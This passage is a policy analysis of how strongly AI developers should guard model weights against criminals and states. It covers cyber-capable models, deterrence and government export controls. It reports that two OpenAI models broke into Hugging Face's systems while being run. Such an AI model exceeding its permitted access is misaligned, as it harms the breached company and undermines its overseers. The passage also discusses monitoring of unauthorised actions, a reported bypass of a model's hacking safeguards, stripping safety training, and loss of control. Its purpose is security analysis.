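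The two sets of results may differ because the testers defined "hardened" differently. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. A state would probably give a stolen model generous resources too, so OpenAI's results may better indicate what the model could do, but they cover only a few targets. In July 2026, two models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which is evidence that models can already breach a real company. Fortune (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model.

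### The conditions OpenAI set for Astra

OpenAI tightened security before it settled on the rating. It isolated risky work, paused some of it, and on 7 August 2026 announced better protection and encryption for the weights.

*Path to Astra* describes what OpenAI required before continuing development and before release. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September. Before release, it trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Vetted defenders were to get access later.

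Most of the release conditions would not constrain someone who stole the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these refusals, the monitoring and the limits on access protect only the hosted model.

Other measures do protect the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The system card also describes tighter controls on access and outgoing data, and monitoring designed to detect theft of the weights. Encryption would defeat an attacker who copied the stored files without the keys, but not one who also got the keys or reached the decrypted weights while the model was running. OpenAI has not given a RAND level for these measures, so outsiders can't tell how well they would work against a state.

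The episode gives some idea of the burden of stricter security. In August, OpenAI reported that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It still released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. Much of this spending was to stop models from misbehaving, and SL4 would probably cost considerably more. But the experience shows that a developer can accept expensive restrictions without stopping its research altogether.

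### Google's case for stopping at SL2+

Google grants that states may want such models, but it expects automated cyber defence and changes in society to limit the harm from a theft. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the loss of innovation.

Google is concerned about weapons and automated AI research partly because they are hard to defend against. It also considers cyberattacks dangerous, but thinks defenders have a better chance against them.

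A company can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to all its users, so a stolen cyber model loses value as companies fix the flaws it can find. It probably does most of its harm in the first weeks or months, whereas a stolen research model may become more valuable over time because it helps the thief build better models.

Defenders can also use AI to find software flaws. In OpenAI's tests, the versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders each completed every task in a set on discovering, analysing and repairing flaws. If defenders use a model to find and fix flaws in their software before a state steals the model, the state will have fewer flaws to exploit.

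Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics of this alarm point to GPT-5.5, which performs about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks but whose release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring about releasing a model with safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about theft, because a thief would not have to go through OpenAI's safeguards as GPT-5.5's users did.

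Google's argument also depends partly on people knowing about the theft. Companies can routinely repair software whether or not anyone has stolen a model, but they are unlikely to take emergency measures, such as disconnecting vulnerable systems, unless they know a theft has happened.

AI developers decide whether security is worth its cost, but they don't bear most of the harm when it fails. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that secretly tampers with an AI system so that it can exploit the change during a war. The tampering wouldn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime. Similarly, if a stolen model helps a state attack hospitals or power companies, most of the harm falls on them and the people they serve. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

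### Can defenders repair flaws fast enough?

Astra's times in OpenAI's tests cover finding flaws and building an attack. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair and test it, and then the owners of the affected computers have to install it. AI could find the flaw and write the repair about as quickly as the attacker can find it and build an attack. AI can also help with testing, but companies have reason to be careful because a mistake in a repair could stop important systems from working. Many owners put off installing repairs or cannot easily turn their systems off to install them.

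OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, then passed the findings to the software's maintainers. When it published the results, OpenAI withheld the products' names because some systems might still be unpatched. It did not report how long the maintainers took to issue patches or how quickly users installed them, so the tests do not show whether defenders can keep up with the speed at which the model attacked.

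A repair protects a computer only once it is installed. Suppose an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day, and the attacker can use it two days later. If the software company releases a repair after 14 days and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it every week, a quarter are still vulnerable two weeks after the release.

| Case | Average time a computer is exposed |
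|---|---|
| Repair released after 14 days; half of the remaining computers install it each week | 22 days |
| Repair released after 2 days; half install it each week | 10 days |
| Repair released after 2 days; half install it every four weeks | 40 days |

In the first case, every computer is exposed for 12 days before the company releases the repair, and the average computer then takes another 10 days to install it. If AI allows the company to release the repair after two days, average exposure falls from 22 days to 12. But if owners also take four times as long to install it, average exposure rises to 42 days.

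Releasing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In one benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra repairs and descriptions for 41 known flaws and asked it to build attacks. Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI warned that Astra might have learned about some of these flaws during training, but Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws disclosed after its training data ended. When models can quickly turn a repair into an attack, computers that have not installed the repair may become easier to attack just after its release.

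Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders. Attackers can try a tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate with others before using it on critical systems. Large defensive projects can take much longer. GCHQ, the British intelligence and cyber security agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence system that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Many smaller defences will arrive sooner, but the five-year estimate is a reason to be cautious about using automated defence to justify weaker security now.

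Defenders are in the best position when they have already used a model for months on software that updates automatically, and in the worst when a state steals a model during development and uses it against equipment that owners rarely update. The most serious attacks that OpenAI considers for Astra include disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure, where fixes can be especially slow because owners may have to stop the machinery to install them.

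Google's recommendation is therefore more convincing for older cyber models than for the newest ones. A developer could protect a new model at SL4 until defenders have had time to use it, then move it to a cheaper level. The developer would still need a permanent SL4 facility, because the next model would soon need the same protection. Until developers have such facilities, they could at least limit how many people and machines can access their newest cyber models.

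### What a state with skilled hackers would gain

A state that can steal a well-protected model probably already has good hackers, so the theft adds less than Astra's abilities might suggest. The stolen model could still let the state's existing staff carry out more attacks or give them abilities they lacked.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its legal framework. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from carrying out more attacks. The third tier, like the Critical threshold, is about new abilities. The second tier describes what small organisations would gain, but a large state can also be short of skilled staff.

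RAND thought a leading cyber nation could carry out 100 or more OC4 operations each year. If a model did half the work of each operation, the same staff could carry out twice as many. The state might not double its results, because officials would still have to choose targets and approve operations, and analysts would still have to make use of what the hackers found.

The extra attacks would probably fall on less important targets, since the state already attacks the ones it values most. Many small companies, local governments and political exiles are safe from skilled hackers only because nobody thinks they are worth the time. A model could make it possible to attack them with little human effort. Thousands of these attacks could do a great deal of harm in total, even if each one might do little.

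If a model kept finding unknown software flaws, a state could also use them more freely. Every use risks discovery, after which the software company can repair the flaw, so a state with only a few has to save them for important operations. A steady supply would also let the state respond faster in a crisis, when it might not have months to prepare an attack.

The evidence for entirely new abilities is weaker. Astra found previously unknown flaws, but skilled human hackers do that too. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra completed nine of the ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59 percent. Its success rate was 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52 percent on avoiding detection. A spy who wants to stay in a network for years needs to avoid detection, so a strong intelligence service might still do better with its own staff in charge.

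These tests compare Astra with other models rather than comparing a team of experts with and without Astra, so they cannot show how much a leading cyber power would gain. A smaller state with few skilled hackers could gain much more from a second-hand copy, including the ability to attack targets it could not reach before.

The harm from a stolen model could be large enough to justify SL4 even if the model only let a leading state carry out its existing attacks much faster and on many more targets. How much harm the theft adds depends on whether the state could soon build a similar model itself.

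### How AI strengthens weak attackers

The other reason to raise security is that cyber models make it easier to steal any model, including ones that a state would not use. With a model that does the work of skilled hackers, a small group can attack like one in a higher RAND class, which has more people, money and experience. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources in this way.

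A model cannot give criminals the government backing that distinguishes OC4 from OC3. It is also much less helpful with bribery, tampering with supplies and physical break-ins than with finding flaws in software. A well-equipped criminal group might therefore match OC4 hackers in skill without becoming a full OC4 attacker.

The invented poison model, which was useful to amateurs and criminals but useless to the state, shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI lets OC2 attackers succeed as often as OC3 attackers did before, and OC3 attackers as often as OC4 attackers did. This assumption is extreme because it ignores everything a state can do that a model cannot.

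| Harm if an amateur steals the model | Harm prevented by moving from SL2 to SL4, before AI | Harm prevented, with stronger attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 5.9 units | 33.4 units |
| 1,000 units | 41.9 units | 307 units |

Moving to SL4 still costs 50 units. If an open-weight model already gives amateurs most of the same help, the harm is 100 units and the move still isn't worthwhile. If there is no such model, the harm is 1,000 units and the move goes from slightly too expensive to clearly worthwhile, even though the state has no use for the model being protected.

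Developers do not necessarily need SL4 for such models. Almost all of the prevented harm in the second row comes from amateurs who now attack like OC3 groups, which SL3 is meant to stop. Stronger attackers therefore first make SL3 necessary where SL2 used to be enough. SL4 becomes necessary for the same model only if criminal groups can match states in the ways that matter for the theft.

Autonomous cyber offence weakens Google's case for SL2+ on weapons models, which assumes that the people who gain most from those models are bad at stealing them. A cyber model might carry out the theft for them. That model could come from a different developer, so a company cannot judge its security needs by testing only its own models.

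Developers can also use AI to defend themselves, and they are better placed to do so than most organisations because they often have the strongest models before anyone else and can repair many of their own systems without waiting for other companies. OpenAI already uses its models to test the boundaries of its research environments with simulated attacks, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Such defences should offset some of the help attackers get from AI, particularly in attacks through software.

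How much it offsets depends on how developers test their defences. RAND based its estimates on attackers without models like Astra, and a system that stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group in 2026 if the group has a stolen or poorly guarded cyber model. Before claiming to meet SL3, a developer should test its defences against people using the best cyber models available, with the safeguards removed.

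## Should general strategic value be a trigger by itself?

Developers can test for specific capabilities in weapons, automated research and cyber offence. The fourth candidate trigger, general strategic value, is much broader. It would require protection against state attackers once a model's overall military, economic or scientific value was great enough, even if the model stayed below the threshold on every test for a particular danger.

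General strategic value justifies having state-level protection ready, but it is a poor way to decide which models need it. Its main advantage as a trigger is that it reflects what states want to steal. However, nobody has found a good way to define how much value is enough, and the obvious measures would have either covered nearly every leading developer in 2026 or missed some of the models most worth stealing.

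### Who has proposed it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an early case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, would become America's most important defence secrets. He thought they would deserve as much protection as the blueprints of its newest bomber or submarine.

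Aschenbrenner didn't think every model needed this protection. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but stealing a model that could automate AI research would wipe out any American lead. His trigger was therefore close to the one for automated research. He assumed AGI would arrive within a few years, and *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) called for more scrutiny of that assumption.

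Nevo argued for a national sprint to SL5 on broader grounds, citing evidence of AI's importance to the whole economy and government. Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent over a decade. Google and Microsoft claimed that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code. In the year to August 2023, the value of AI-related federal contracts rose by almost 1,200 percent, to $4.6 billion.

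These figures are more relevant to sabotage than to theft. A company whose code is largely written by a model still has that model if a foreign intelligence service copies it, but if the service secretly alters the model, any code it writes could be unsafe. Nevo's plan covers both dangers, but industry-wide forecasts can't show which models a rival would gain most from stealing.

Nevo's plan doesn't depend on a threshold. It calls for the US to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, so that they are available if a model becomes strategically important. Developers might not have to use all of them immediately.

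Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest any developer's policy comes to a strategic-value trigger, because in principle it also covers energy, robotics and weapons development. Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess. The threshold is still narrower than Nevo's idea, because it requires a model to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that greatly improved an army's logistics might be very valuable to a state without meeting that requirement.

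### What states want to steal

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure how much harm a user could do with a model, but states choose their targets by how much they want the model. A model that scored low on all these tests could still be attractive to a foreign government because it was excellent at engineering, planning and analysing intelligence.

Multiplier CG's *Securing AI from exfiltration* gives an extreme example in which a state uses a stolen model for military, surveillance and economic purposes to make its rule permanent. Tests for help with weapons or hacking could easily miss such a model.

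Recent cases suggest that thieves want general knowledge about AI. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, prosecutors allege that staff used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

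Neither case involved a known theft of weights, and officials have not publicly linked the second to a state. The two cases are better evidence that spies target a leading company's secrets than that they target any particular model.

A model's value to a thief can also differ from the harm that theft would cause. A state might gain a great deal by using a stolen model to run its hospitals and factories more efficiently, but this counts as harm only if lead denial is a sound goal. Strategic value mainly raises the chance of an attempt in the formula for expected harm, so developers still have to estimate the marginal harm separately.

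### Three problems with the trigger

Any threshold for strategic value would be fairly arbitrary, because economic and military value usually grows a little with each new model. A weapons threshold, by contrast, can describe a definite change, such as a team no longer needing a rare specialist. Strategic value also depends on what rivals have, so a model may lose most of it within months if a competitor catches up.

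Nearly every leading model has some strategic value, so a low threshold would require protection against state attackers almost permanently. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, argues that this protection would greatly slow both safety research and other AI research. Aschenbrenner thought a 10 percent slowdown would be worthwhile, because a lead that grows at 90 percent speed is better than one that a rival steals.

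Whether Aschenbrenner is right depends on how much security slows American research. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If security slowed American research by 10 percent and China's pace stayed the same, the US would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, and the lead would last more than five years. If security slowed it by 30 percent, the lead would last less than two years, even if nobody stole anything. Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that the protection works, and that without it rivals would steal everything at once.

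The third problem is that a developer could cite national security to protect its profits, since a model that is valuable to a rival state is usually valuable to a rival company too. Leading American labs do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The same labs are asking Congress for an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant it only to labs that regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests.

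The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also complains that leaders of closed-model labs portray their open competitors as inherently risky. Both institutes want more open competition, and neither shows that a lab has invented a threat. But closed-model labs do have a conflict of interest, and outsiders would find a claim of strategic value harder to check than a claim that a model helps people make weapons. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to publish test results, since developers can disclose a model's abilities while still guarding its weights.

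Strategic value can even be a reason to publish a model. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that some American officials and commentators fear China is using its open-weight models to make US companies dependent on Chinese AI. If they are right, those models are strategically valuable partly because anyone can download them.

### How governments treat model weights

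The US government has treated advanced models as strategic assets several times, but without a stable definition of which ones qualify. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricted the export of weights for the most advanced American models. The rule aimed to allow storage of these weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. It did not cover published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this encouraged other countries to turn to open-source AI. The Trump administration later chose not to enforce the rule.

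In June 2026, President Trump directed defence and intelligence agencies to help "willing" companies secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". The help listed in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes staff vetting, simulated attacks, data-centre security and technical support like that given to defence contractors. This suggests the government sees AI developers as something like arms suppliers. But the programme is voluntary, and the memorandum does not define "cutting-edge" or set a capability threshold.

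The same month, the Commerce Department came closer to naming particular models as strategic assets. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes press reports that officials acted after hearing of a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. In the order, the department cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services.

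Two weeks later, the department allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and later withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks". A senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the original order (S&P Global, 2026).

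Because the government acted without a published threshold, other developers could not tell which abilities would bring similar restrictions on their models. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish technical criteria once it had identified them. The order restricted who could use the models, so it would have done little to stop a spy from stealing the weights. The reported concern was hacking, which a cyber trigger would already cover.

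American officials have been more consistent in describing distillation as theft. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US could sanction Chinese companies for it. When The Straits Times reported on the disclosure plan in November, the government had not punished any.

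Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were "realities" that companies and the government had to guard against. The US then tightened its controls on computing power, announcing rules in November that restrict remote access to advanced American chips (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026).

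In December, US officials agreed deadlines with six companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord. The deadlines listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cover auditors, board committees and controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, but not the theft of model weights. Days earlier, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) had urged Washington to treat the security of AI labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*.

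*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as they already do for nuclear facilities, and attach required safeguards to each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not general strategic value.

Most of China's leading publicly known models are open-weight, according to Multiplier CG. The developers chose this, so it doesn't establish what the Chinese government thinks about weights as strategic assets. If the government restricted future releases, it still could not recover the weights that Chinese companies had already published.

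### Four ways to measure strategic value

**Months of lead** is an estimate of how long a rival would need to match a model without stealing it. At the six-and-a-half-month gap reported in late 2026, whether a model triggers protection depends almost entirely on where regulators set the threshold.

| Lead required for protection | How long a typical new American model would have qualified |
|---|---|
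| 12 months | Never |
| 6 months | About two weeks after release |
| 3 months | About three and a half months after release |

With a three-month threshold, a leading developer that released a new model every few months would almost always have had a model under protection. Unreleased models would have qualified for protection for longer, because the reported gap is based on models that outsiders can test.

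The gap is similar for most other countries, because they can download Chinese open-weight models. Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors in AI, and even a state with no strong model of its own may be only about half a year behind.

The value of a lead also depends on what the AI can do, not just on how many months the lead is. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Aschenbrenner thought a lead of even a few months could be militarily decisive once AI surpassed people. The same lead in chatbots that mostly help with office work would matter much less.

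**Capability indices.** An index combines many test results into one score, which makes it easy to set a precise threshold. But more and more models will cross a fixed threshold. If the gap stayed at its 2026 size, Chinese models would reach a given score about six and a half months after the first American model. If their developers released the weights, protecting other models with the same score would prevent little. Regulators would have to keep raising the threshold, which would make the index another measure of the American lead.

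An index based on a restricted version of a model can also understate the capabilities a thief would get, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-6 Astra on hacking tasks suggests. So regulators would have to test the least restricted version.

Companies already measure revenue, and it gives some idea of how useful customers find their models. By that measure, OpenAI and Anthropic would have stood out in 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earned only about 10 percent as much as those two, according to 80,000 Hours. But that difference greatly exaggerates the gap in ability, partly because Chinese companies give away many of their best models.

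Revenue is least useful for identifying the models that a state might want most. An unreleased research model earns nothing directly, and a cyber model that only vetted customers can use may earn little. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 earned nothing while Anthropic kept them disabled in June, when the US government was most worried about foreigners getting them.

**Military and intelligence use.** If armed forces rely on a model, a rival has a reason to study or sabotage it. But this measure would have covered much of the industry in 2026. In May, the US Department of War agreed with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

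A military contract is also a late signal, because a spy could steal a model long before the military starts using it. One aim of the June memorandum was to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff, which suggests that the public often gets new models first.

Some models that armed forces use don't need to be secret. The memorandum tells agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products. For an open-weight model, the military only has to prevent anyone from altering its copy. Protecting the military's copy of a closed model is not enough if the developer keeps the same weights on a less secure network.

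Military use is still the most informative of the four measures if regulators look at the particular task the model performs. A model that writes routine reports for the army needs much less protection than one a country relies on to detect missiles or plan operations. But regulators would then be judging a specific military capability, and could set a threshold for it instead of relying on general strategic value.

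## Do stopping misuse and denying rivals a lead call for defence against different attackers?

Stopping misuse can require protection against state attackers, just as denying rivals a lead does. Some states might misuse a stolen model, lose their copy of it or run it carelessly. If every state could be trusted with a capability that terrorists can't, a developer could protect a dangerous model at SL3, and pay for SL4 or SL5 only to keep a rival state from catching up.

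### The two goals side by side

| | Misuse prevention | Lead denial |
|---|---|---|
| Feared user | Terrorists, criminals and others who might cause mass harm | A rival state, its armed forces and its companies |
| Feared thief | Mostly OC3: criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, insiders | OC4 and OC5: the rival's intelligence services |
| Tolerable leaks | Theft by a state that guards its copy and does no harm with it | Theft by a group that has few chips and keeps the model to itself |
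| How long secrecy must last | Until defences improve, perhaps many years | Until the rival would have caught up anyway, perhaps months |
| Triggers that serve the goal | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber offence | Automated AI research; general strategic value; cyber offence |
| Simple answer | About SL3 | SL4 or SL5 |

A public leak defeats both goals, because terrorists and rival states can download the same file.

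Denying rivals a lead calls for stronger protection than stopping misuse does, but stopping misuse may require protection for longer. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, so a typical American model stops giving its owner a lead within a year. A model that helps amateurs start a pandemic may stay dangerous for much longer.

The extra time greatly increases the risk of theft. If a system barely meets Dean's definition of its security level and faces a new, independent attempt every two months, the chance that its weights are stolen is about 14 percent over six months and 79 percent over five years. A developer that barely meets SL3 may therefore fail to keep a weapons model from criminals for long enough, even if no state ever targets it.

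### The case for stopping at SL3

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the two goals separately. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and to restrain rival powers by deterrence. They ask developers to secure their weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, such as an employee who believes that AI should be free. They don't give a RAND security level, but the protection they describe is close to SL3.

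Hendrycks and his co-authors explicitly reject security against the most capable states. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. They think this would damage American competitiveness without stopping espionage.

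They also think that the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than its theft by a superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to make biological weapons. That is a good reason to deal with public leaks first, but it does not show that theft by a state is harmless, and it has little bearing on models whose main danger isn't biological.

Their scheme also has no equivalent of RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most intelligence agencies, including some that work for the pariah states on their list of rogue actors. It compares only three standards: ordinary corporate security, security against well-financed terrorist groups (roughly SL3), and security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (roughly SL5).

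### A weak state that would misuse the model

A government can be poor, isolated and far behind in AI and still be very good at stealing. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that North Korea, for example, has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

States with few hackers of their own can buy some of what they need. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes a tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments. It took over an iPhone by sending a message the owner didn't have to open, then let the customer read other messages and record sound and video. Breaking into an employee's phone could reveal who has access to the weights and whom to bribe or threaten, though copying a terabyte of weights would take much more.

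The important distinction is therefore between attackers that threats can deter and those they can't. Hendrycks and colleagues make this distinction themselves, proposing to influence the intentions of superpowers but limit the capabilities of rogue actors, who are less predictable. If even one unpredictable government has an intelligence service at OC4, preventing misuse requires SL4 for any model that government might use to cause a catastrophe.

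The argument for SL4 is stronger for models that help with cyberattacks than for models that help make contagious weapons, because even a reckless government has more reason to hold back from starting a pandemic than from launching cyberattacks.

### A state that arms proxies

A government that fears retaliation might let someone else carry out the attack. It could give the stolen weights to a militia or a criminal gang, but then it would lose control of the weights. It would be safer to run the model on its own servers and let the group use it, much as an AI company serves its customers. The government could then choose which tasks to allow and cut the group off at any time.

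A state can let proxies use the model without giving them the weights, which makes arming proxies more plausible than the earlier discussion of sales and leaks might suggest. Only users the state accepts could then misuse the model. The most likely result is more attacks of the kind the state already sponsors, rather than access for terrorists in general.

Deterrence is weak here because the victim may not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attacks carried out with AI may be harder to trace, which makes them more tempting. They suggest that developers could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not this is true. A general might then hesitate to rely on a stolen model for planning a war, but an official who lent it to hackers would risk much less.

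### A state that loses its own copy

A state that steals a model and wants to keep its advantage over rivals will try to guard its copy, which also helps prevent misuse. But it may not be able to protect that copy well.

China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, even though the United States had strong reasons to guard them. According to Ladish, the attackers first broke into the less secure of the many companies working on the aircraft, then used that access to reach others. A state that shared a stolen model among ministries, laboratories and contractors would create the same weakness. If one contractor kept the model at SL2, a terrorist group that could not have beaten the developer's SL3 might be able to steal it from the contractor.

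After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a precedent for urging China to keep track of its AI chips. The same reasoning would favour helping a rival protect a model it had stolen, but the victim would first have to discover the theft, and the rival would have to admit to it.

A state could also spread the capability without leaking the stolen weights. If Chinese companies got a stolen American model and trained their own open-weight models on its answers, they could make much of its capability public by releasing those models. Terrorists would then benefit from the theft even if the state kept the stolen copy perfectly secure.

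### A rival that takes less care

A rival can also cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Ladish argues that most plans for handling very capable models depend on a cautious developer, such as one that uses a model for research but restricts it because it doesn't fully trust the model's goals. A government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow such a plan, and may build a larger version instead. Multiplier CG lists a similar danger, in which a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls, and loses control of the resulting superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work).

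Safety training before the theft would not solve this, because the thief could remove it. Ladish's group did so with Llama 2, an early open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars.

This case fits neither column of the table because everyone could suffer, as with misuse by terrorists, but the thief is the rival superpower that lead denial is meant to stop. SL3 protection would be almost irrelevant. The developer would need SL5 if such a model attracted a top-priority operation.

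How much protecting a model from theft improves safety depends on what happens during the delay it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival that steals the model today has a 6 percent chance of losing control of it, and that without the theft it would build a similar model in six months. If nobody learns how to make such models safer in those six months, the risk is still 6 percent and the protection has only postponed it. If safety research finds a way to halve the risk and the rival adopts it, the protection has helped reduce the risk to 3 percent. A developer that wants this benefit should guard its weights but publish its safety research.

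The argument also assumes that the thief would be more careless than the original developer. This is likely but not certain, since two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI itself was running them. Even an equally careful thief would add to the danger, because a second group would be running the model. If each group had an independent 6 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 12 percent.

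### Deterrence instead of denial

Hendrycks and colleagues have a different answer to rival superpowers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power spies on the others' AI projects and sabotages any that seems close to escaping control or giving its owner a monopoly on superintelligence. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Because each power expects its rivals to respond this way, none tries for a monopoly.

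If deterrence works, a superpower gains less from stealing a model, because its rivals can sabotage whatever it tries to build with the model. Hendrycks and colleagues place weight theft among the milder steps on their escalation ladder, at the same level as secretly degrading a training run.

Very strong security would undermine this arrangement. They compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the US and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that people who favour deterrence should not pursue security level 5, because weaker security lets rivals see what a project is doing and stop it by hacking instead of bombing. He argues that people who would rather see the US win the race should harden its data centres in advance.

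Theft might even make war less likely. Delaney points out that a country that can keep stealing the leader's models, and has enough chips to use them, may never fall far enough behind to need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it no longer had any hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

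Critics doubt that sabotage can deter anyone reliably. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, the launch of a nuclear attack, and that MAIM does not work the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully autonomous AI research as the line, as a starting point.

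According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because giving up the project would leave the state about as badly off as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated sabotage would still slow the project and force the state to spend money on defences. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a delaying tactic but a weaker defence of deterrence, because a state that continues its project despite sabotage has not been deterred.

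Speed is a further difficulty. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis argued that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They reply that most forecasts put the time at months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses an earlier proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium enforced, if necessary, by air strikes on data centres. That proposal assumes that other countries can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Stolen weights would make detection harder, because the thief skips the long training run that might have revealed its project.

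Delaney has put rough numbers on the main steps of the argument:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone had superintelligence
- a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- a 60 percent chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war

These estimates multiply to about 25 percent. They are one person's judgements, and some of the remaining 75 percent covers cases in which China never feels threatened. Still, a one in four chance is too low to justify a developer leaving its most dangerous models open to theft and relying on deterrence to limit the damage.

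The choice may also be less stark than Delaney's advice suggests. For deterrence to work, rivals must be able to see and damage a project, but they don't need to be able to copy the model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections in which an AI system checks the code at a data centre and reports only whether the project has broken agreed limits. Such inspections could reassure a rival superpower while the weights stayed strictly protected. They would do less to reassure a country like Russia if its main hope of keeping up was to steal the weights.

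### States under a shared safety regime

Anthropic would exempt some states from the list of attackers for another reason: states bound by a credible safety regime would not have to protect their model weights from each other.

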